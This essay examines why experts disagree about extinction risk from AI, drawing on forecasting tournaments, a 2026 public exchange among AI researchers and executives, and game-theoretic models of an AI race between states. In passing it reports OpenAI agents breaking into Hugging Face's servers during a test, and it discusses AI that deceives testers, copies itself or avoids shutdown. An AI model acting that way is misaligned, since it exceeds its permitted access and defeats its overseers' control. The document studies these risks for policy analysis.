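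### AI as a normal technology, and harms in the present

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, think AI could matter as much as electricity. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the change will take decades, because institutions adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this delay offers protection, because a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would fail at minor jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with major ones. They regard deception by AI systems during tests as an important engineering problem that developers can look for and work on.

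Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI system needs access to money, machinery or computer networks before it can do much, and that people can restrict that access with audits, narrow permissions and emergency shutdowns. They would rather strengthen society's defences than limit advanced AI to a few trusted developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers.

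The Hugging Face intrusion fits part of this account. The agents misbehaved during a test, the company found out, and no catastrophe followed. But OpenAI was running highly capable agents before its containment worked, and competition gives every developer a reason to do the same. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies offers little protection if the dangerous system is still inside the laboratory that built it.

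Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, creative work taken as training data, and the growing power of a few companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, makes a related complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that AI poses many real risks, but thinks the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

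This criticism combines a judgement about the risk of extinction with a claim that the risk gets too much attention. A person could accept the second and still think the danger is real. The claim about attention can at least be tested. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public concern and did not test whether existential risk takes up the limited time legislatures have to debate AI.

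### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and technology executives signed it, according to Veiga. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but not LeCun or Ng.

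The signers agreed that the risk was real enough to deserve serious effort from governments. Because the statement was only one sentence long, it left almost everything else open:

- **Probability.** Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 50%.
- **Cause.** Extinction "from AI" could mean a system beyond human control or a terrorist using AI to design a virus.
- **Timing.** The statement gave no date.
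- **Remedy.** A global priority might require more research, a licensing system or a ban. The comparison does not settle the matter, because governments limit nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections but deal with pandemics largely through monitoring and vaccines.

Altman and Amodei could therefore sign the statement and continue building more powerful models without contradicting it. Because its wording was broad, scientists and their industry could support it together, but it contained nothing specific for diplomats to negotiate.

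In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published a much more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people as different as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

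The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement would also make scientific disagreement a reason to keep rules in force, whereas governments often treat it as a reason to wait before imposing them. LeCun's confidence would not be enough to lift the ban while Hinton and Bengio remained unconvinced. The statement doesn't specify how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows, who would measure it, or how anyone would enforce a ban in several countries at once.

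Hinton's support for a prohibition is compatible with his preference for steering AI development over slowing it if the ban covers only superintelligence and lighter regulation covers everything else. However, developers may not know in advance whether a new model will be superintelligent.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes. He said people at Anthropic understood them but believed that no one else would act responsibly,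 so they had to get there first.

Coxon argued that private companies should not make this gamble on everyone's behalf. Coxon was optimistic about coordination and suggested that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on the pace of development. Preventing a global race, however, might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. The posts reached over 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

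Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

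Press coverage quickly focused on the number. Tom's Hardware began its headline with it (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*), and Veiga attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon, whose thread contains no probability. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was arguably more informative about what scientists believe, because it described the state of work that Hubinger directs, whereas the percentage was a guess about the future.

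In a BBC interview on 9 September, Hinton called a one-in-ten risk of human extinction over the next ten years "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). According to 凤凰网's account of the interview, he said that nobody knew how to produce a sensible estimate, because humanity had never faced a technology that might soon be smarter than people, but that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%. He also said that he had once expected the danger to be 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten years or less. His uncertainty is as good a reason to distrust a confident estimate of 10% as a confident estimate of 1%.

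Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay that asked companies and governments to slow the development of the most capable models. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says that the plan relied on cooperation between laboratories and between countries, with more outside observers. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but points out that the plan still involved building more advanced AI. Amodei and Coxon shared much of their assessment of the danger but disagreed about whether a worried company should keep competing to build such systems.

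Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warnings in a CBS interview later that month. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but saw safety as an engineering problem that companies should spend more on, under existing laws. In a podcast released on 23 September, he said that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He argued that frightening forecasts also do harm, for example if young people avoid college because they expect AI to take their jobs.

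Huang's 0% and Hubinger's 10% can both be true, because they cover different periods. If the risk were zero until the end of 2030 and 2% a year for the six years after that, the total would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

Huang was responding to talk of catastrophe by the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the period to 2036. A headline that sets 0% against 10% therefore exaggerates how much their statements differ about any single year, though they would surely disagree about the later years as well.

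Despite their dispute, Hinton and Huang agree that the 10% does not come from a scientific calculation. Huang concludes that people should stop making such predictions. Hinton replied in October that he had only been pointing to a serious possibility, not predicting anything specific. Huang's zero has no better scientific basis, and it is the bolder claim because it leaves no room for error.

### Scientists, executives and their interests

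News coverage often groups these speakers together as "AI experts" or "AI leaders", but their work and their incentives differ.

| Speaker | Role | Interests that could influence the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Scientist | Has not worked for Google since 2023, but his public reputation is now tied to his warnings |
| Bengio | Scientist | Needs funding for LawZero's alternative to AI agents |
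| LeCun | Scientist and company founder | His new company, AMI Labs, pursues an alternative to large language models |
| Ng | Scientist and investor | Backs AI startups that new rules could burden |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Scientists | Known for a book and newsletter criticising exaggerated claims about AI |
| Marcus | Scientist and writer | Has staked his reputation on the limits of language models |
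| Coxon | Former industry researcher | Gained a large audience, but gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before its stock-market listing |
| Hubinger | Industry scientist | Works for Anthropic and leads the kind of research the warning would support |
| Amodei | Executive with a scientific background | Runs Anthropic, which must satisfy investors and compete with other laboratories |
| Huang | Executive | Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would make less valuable |

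When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve some extra weight. Hubinger had little to gain commercially from saying that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had no plan for its central safety problem. Huang's dismissal of the danger suits Nvidia, so it is weaker evidence for an outsider, although he may well believe it.

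Insiders' testimony also has limits. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered the thread useful evidence of what people at the two companies think. But Marcus separated what Coxon was in a position to know from what was speculative or beyond Coxon's expertise, a distinction the media rarely make. Someone who spends three years at the laboratories can learn that colleagues are afraid, but that experience isn't enough to establish that the fear is justified.

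Sceptics disagree about why the companies issue warnings. Ng thinks they want to influence regulation. Huang suspects that they want relief from existing laws. LeCun believes that many of the people involved are sincere but "paranoid". He blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. LeCun's explanation fits best with Coxon's report that senior researchers express the same fears in private, where they have no customer or regulator to impress. If the researchers are sincere, a government cannot dismiss their warnings just by exposing a commercial motive, though the researchers may still be wrong.

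## Why the disagreement persists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice organised a long and careful discussion between the two sides. Each time, the participants argued for weeks or months and their estimates ended nearly as far apart as they began, though one might expect the gap to narrow if both sides mean what they say.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

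The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other fields relevant to human survival. The tournament had four stages. Participants revised their forecasts in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments.

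Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to do that, so the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and earned a higher score the closer they came. Prizes for good written explanations also gave participants a financial reason to persuade one another.

The institute's account of the AI results, co-written by Hadshar, gives these medians from the end of the tournament:

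| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. These figures are easy to confuse with the headline results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which cover extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and include experts from every field.

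*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn, and another doubted that written comments, with long waits between replies, could handle such a complicated subject. Readers also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. The experts in this tournament were therefore probably more worried than their profession as a whole.

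Sceptics can cite one result from reciprocal scoring, that the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps only because they belong to a small social circle and know how its members think.

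### Eight weeks with an opponent

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together to find the source of their disagreement. It involved fewer people and much closer contact. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

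The sceptics read the case for AI risk beforehand and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

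Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one mentioned understanding an argument better, and that argument was about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

The two groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. The median estimate of the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Estimates varied within each group, however. By the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%.

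The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how stubborn AI researchers are in general. People with more moderate views might have changed their minds more. But the study does show that some well-informed people can spend two months on the question with moderators and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so governments waiting for experts to settle it through discussion may wait a long time.

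### How much the cruxes explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each event, participants said how likely it was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. Nearly all the questions had a deadline of 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that no single near-term question explained more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement between the camps. The question that narrowed it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculate that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents' risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or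 by roughly 5%. Several surprising results together might narrow the gap further, but the study did not ask about combinations.

Part of this result is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the possible future ones, weighted by how likely they are:

present estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it does not.

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Anyone who starts with a very low estimate will expect to change it very little. Sceptics would still respond to evidence. Their median would rise tenfold if METR made such a finding, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

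### Four explanations

Experts might disagree because they have different information or interests, start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes, or demand different kinds of proof. The evidence best fits the last two explanations.

Field's survey gives some evidence that sceptics have not heard the arguments. Field asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the theory behind Hinton's warning about subgoals. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who viewed AI as a "controllable tool" tended to know less about such concepts than those who viewed it as an "uncontrollable agent". Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that humans can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

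But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because worried people study the subject more. Field tested the effect of information directly by giving each respondent one of four texts at random, including a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 of the 111 respondents were left by that stage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

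The adversarial collaboration was a harder test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement, and its results suggest that it mostly does not. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each camp for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other camp had written. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reached a compatible result from public debate. It used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. The method has to infer premises that speakers left unstated, so individual results are open to argument. None of these studies tested whether people inside the laboratories know something that outsiders do not.

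The two groups in the adversarial collaboration started from different views of how fast the world changes. The sceptics reasoned that it usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to disappear within a lifetime. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

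Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics doubted that such a system could quickly gain physical power and overcome human resistance. The tournament's results also suggest that the disagreement is about more than when advanced AI will arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants were told to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

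The two camps in the adversarial collaboration gave much closer estimates when they considered the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The longer period may explain much of this convergence, but the question also counted outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, so it is hard to tell how much.

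The two sides applied different standards of proof. The concerned participants were willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Both standards are defensible, because long arguments often contain a mistake, but a catastrophe that happens only once provides no earlier cases to learn from.

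The camps also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs a special explanation. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Modest disagreement about each step towards extinction can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. If extinction requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

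Koçak and colleagues find a similar contrast between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the permanent control of superintelligence impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers, as they have with spam. Yampolskiy compares perfect safety to a perpetual motion machine and stresses that humanity would not get a second chance. Their disagreement is largely about whether people could recover from early failures, and no failure so far has been serious enough to settle that.

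Financial interests may explain what some executives say in public, but they do not explain the estimates in these studies well. The adversarial collaboration paid participants by the hour, whatever they concluded, and kept their names out of its report. Most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters with no obvious stake in selling AI. Social ties are a more plausible explanation. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people they respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal important new evidence, but they accept that some participants may simply defer to their peers.

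### Forecasting records since 2022

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have now been resolved. The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions about four AI milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the progress that occurred a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

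This lead did not extend to other subjects. Experts overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than superforecasters did, and across all the settled questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a government cannot use the results so far to decide whose views on extinction to trust most.

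People who worry about AI can forecast its progress well. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Three-quarters of them had put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform humans at everything above 10%. The group's median forecasts were nearly exact on two difficult tests of AI ability, one in mathematics and one in machine-learning research. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The survey had no group of sceptics for comparison, but respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this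 later.

Good forecasts of AI progress leave most of the dispute about catastrophe untouched. In the adversarial collaboration, dividing each camp's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI by 2100 gives a rough idea of how dangerous it thinks such AI would be:

- concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%;
- sceptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%.

Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and no benchmark measures that. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, sceptics would have to admit that it came sooner than they expected, but they might still expect people to control it.

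The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe would be about 98%. On the sceptics' estimate, it is almost 100%. Seven years without a catastrophe would therefore be little help in deciding between the two views, although they would count against people who expect disaster by the end of the decade. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

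### What would change each camp's mind

Forecasting records cannot settle the disagreement, so the cruxes are a better guide to what might settle it. The table gives median answers from the adversarial collaboration. For comparison, the overall medians were 20% to 25% for the concerned group and about 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk estimate if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk estimate if it happens |
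|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Progress towards technologies that could kill everyone | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
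| A solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The sceptics would respond most to demonstrations of danger, especially power-seeking AI or new means of killing on a huge scale. The concerned participants paid more attention to progress on alignment. Their estimate would also fall somewhat if AI kept progressing until 2030 and testers had still not found the dangerous abilities. Evidence that would reassure one camp may therefore not reassure the other. Solving alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by about nine-tenths, but the sceptics already expected people to solve it.

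Faster economic growth before 2030, compulsory testing of models and AI writing academic articles by itself are popular topics of public debate, but neither camp expected to learn much from them. No single event in the study would have brought the two camps' medians together. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen to 1.3% after the most alarming event, a series of AI incidents with rising death tolls, and the median concerned participant's would have fallen to 2% after the most reassuring one.

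These answers are rough. When asked quickly about such a series of deadly incidents, the concerned group said its risk estimate would be 37%, but it gave 17% on a more detailed version of the question. Participants had to guess what else would be true in a world where the event had occurred. The incidents might show that AI is dangerous, for example, or they might frighten governments into acting.

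People can also disagree about what a crux means. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant in the question about METR. An AI that rents space from several cloud companies and restarts its copies when one fails would be much less impressive than one that breaks into secure computing centres. Such details matter in judging cases like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, because breaking into a company's servers is only part of what the question requires.

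McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions, and produced 75. More precise questions could make it harder for either camp to explain away an unwelcome answer in 2030. They might affect policy less than one would think, because many of the sceptics already found their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

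## When two states can treat a danger as shared

A government can accept a risk estimate and still see no point in holding back, because the outcome also depends on its rival. If the rival keeps racing anyway, holding back may reduce the danger only slightly and give the rival the lead. Disagreement among scientists can therefore affect cooperation through both a government's own view of the danger and its guess about what the other government believes.

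### Exposure, belief and belief about the rival

For two states to share a risk, the danger must threaten both, each government must believe the danger is real, and each must believe the other government does too. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

Two states can face the same danger without believing that they do. In the 1960s, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators already threatened the ozone layer, which protects every country from ultraviolet light, but chemists did not explain the threat until 1974.

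Governments can also believe in a danger that does not exist. During the Second World War, some physicists working on the American atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take even a small chance of ending humanity. Calculations then showed that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. If Washington and Berlin had both gone on believing that it could, they would have had a sincere reason to stop building it, even though the danger was not real. LeCun would put fears of extinction from AI in the same category.

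Two governments may also both be exposed to a danger and privately worried about it without either knowing that the other is. Suppose advisers in both capitals warn that losing control of AI is a real possibility, while both leaders promise their voters or their party victory in the AI race. Each side hears only the promise and concludes that its rival is unafraid. The public statements of September 2026 could easily have led to this misunderstanding. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi's opening remark that AI should stay "always under human control", and Trump's comment earlier that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Xi gave up nothing by saying this, so a suspicious American official could ignore it, while a Chinese official had little reason to doubt that Trump meant what he said.

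A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing gives a reason for such suspicion in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), arguing that states now compete to define the danger. On this account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models casts Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. A government that sees its rival's warnings as part of this competition will discount even the sincere ones. The essay doesn't show that officials do this, and the scholar still considers cooperation indispensable, preferably through several competing approaches rather than one agreed framework.

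A government may also overestimate its rival's fear and hold back as a result, letting the rival take the lead.

### Knowing that harm will cross the border

In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov found that reliable knowledge of an environmental problem's consequences across borders mattered much more to whether governments agreed on common rules than knowledge of how extensive the problem was. Knowing the cross-border consequences let governments work out what they stood to lose.

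Ozone and forests illustrate the difference. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still unsure how much ozone had been lost, but they knew that losing it would expose people everywhere to more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer. Forest loss was recorded reasonably well, but the harm that felling trees in one country does to others was much harder to establish. Governments have never agreed on a binding global forest treaty. The comparison covers few cases, and costs may explain part of the contrast. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for ozone-destroying gases, but forested countries would have had to give up income from timber and farmland.

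For AI, the extent of the problem is how often models deceive their testers or resist being switched off. The cross-border danger is that a system that escaped in California might do serious damage in Shanghai. If Dimitrov's pattern applies to AI, governments could feel exposed without first agreeing on how common misalignment is. They would still need convincing evidence of what an escaped system could do abroad, and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration showed that experts disagree about its potential for catastrophic harm. Smaller harms are easier to demonstrate, because an agent that can break into one company's servers can also break into servers in another country.

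### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how belief about a rival affects a decision. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superhuman AI or restrain themselves. A catastrophe costs each of them 100. A state that races alone gains 2 and its rival loses 2, and if both race, neither gains on the other. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if both race, 0.8*p* if only one does, and zero if neither does. State A can then expect these results:

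| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0 | −2 − 80*p* |
| A races | 2 − 80*p* | −100*p* |

If B restrains itself, A does better to do the same when 0 is greater than 2 − 80*p*, which means when *p* is above 2.5%. If B races, A does better to restrain itself when −2 − 80*p* is greater than −100*p*, which means when *p* is above 10%. A's choice therefore depends on its own risk estimate:

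- above 10%, A restrains itself whatever B does;
- between 2.5% and 10%, A restrains itself only if it expects B to;
- below 2.5%, A races whatever B does.

The medians from different expert groups fall into all three ranges. LEAP's is 2% if AI progresses slowly, the AI researchers' is 5%, and the safety leaders' is 25%. These figures cover different outcomes and do not assume a race, so they are not estimates of *p*. But two governments that consulted different experts could easily end up in different ranges.

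In the middle range, everything turns on trust. Suppose A puts *p* at 5% and let *q* be its confidence that B will restrain itself. Restraint then gives A an expected result of −6(1 − *q*), and racing gives −2*q* − 5(1 − *q*). Restraint is better when

−6 + 6*q* > −5 + 3*q*, so *q* > 1/3.

The less dangerous A thinks the race is, the more confident it must be that B will show restraint. If *p* is A's estimate of the risk and *q* is its confidence in B's restraint, the condition is *q* > (1 − 10*p*) / (30*p*). A must be more than about 78% confident if it puts the risk at 3%, one-third confident at 5%, and about 8% confident at 8%.

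Now suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's leaders take the danger seriously, and an 80% chance that they will hold back if they do. It expects leaders who dismiss the danger to race. A's confidence in B's restraint is then 50% × 80% = 40%, above the one-third A needs to hold back itself. Then well-known scientists in B's capital start calling the danger a fantasy on television, and A lowers its first estimate to 40%. Its confidence in B's restraint falls to 32%, so A races. Neither A's estimate of the danger nor the private opinion of B's leaders has changed. B's leaders can foresee A's reaction, so they now have less reason to trust A as well.

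A visible dispute can also raise a state's confidence that its rival is worried about the danger. If Chinese officials had assumed that everyone in the American industry cared only about winning, the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei would have been evidence that some influential Americans were afraid. The effect depends on whether the dispute makes the rival's leaders look more or less worried than the observer had supposed.

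### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Theorists disagree about which range the real contest falls in. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This corresponds to the middle range.

The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence is that it would let its owner defeat even a nuclear-armed state. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system that powerful would also threaten its own maker if it escaped, and that a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. They accept that a state acting alone might still rationally build one. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if it does not. It fears Chinese dominance as much as extinction, so it goes ahead. An agreement that stopped both countries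 would remove both dangers. They argue that joint restraint is so much better than a race that each side could accept some doubt about the other's compliance.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues the opposite, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does even though both would be better off if both stopped. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misalignment as a prospective one. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The conclusion follows almost directly from this definition of security, which leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. The model reasonably describes a government that does not believe in the danger or thinks it too distant to matter. In the worked example, such a government would put *p* below 2.5%.

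Whether a state restrains itself depends as much on what it could gain by racing alone as on the risk. If A gained 20 instead of 2 by racing alone, and B lost 20 instead of 2, the thresholds in the example would rise from 2.5% and 10% to 25% and 100%. A would then have no reason to restrain itself while B raced, however high it estimated the risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model of this relationship. They assume that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and ask how bad losing control must be, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state would pause. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that it must be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good if the rival also pauses, and about 8.9 times as bad if the rival keeps racing. When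 the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A government that regards loss of control as the end of its country would easily pass these thresholds. Sceptics will object to the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues base partly on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, although readers can check the mathematics independently of their views. A more basic limitation is that both states in the model know how damaging a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future work let the states hold different beliefs about this, as happens when experts disagree.

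### Where the example departs from reality

The worked example also makes cooperation look simpler than it is. In the example, the risk falls to zero if both states stop, but in reality a third country or a well-funded company could carry on. Governments are not single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders face elections every four years and may prefer short-term gains, and domestic opponents can block a commitment that a president wants.

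Another simplification is that neither state benefits if both race. Suppose instead that the medicines and growth expected from AI were worth 3 to each state if both raced. A government that put the risk at 5% would expect to lose 2 in a race, so it would still prefer joint restraint. A government that put the risk at 1% would expect to gain 2, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty. Without those benefits, both governments would prefer an enforceable treaty to a race. Expert disagreement is therefore a greater obstacle to a treaty when the technology is valuable, and better inspections cannot remove that obstacle.

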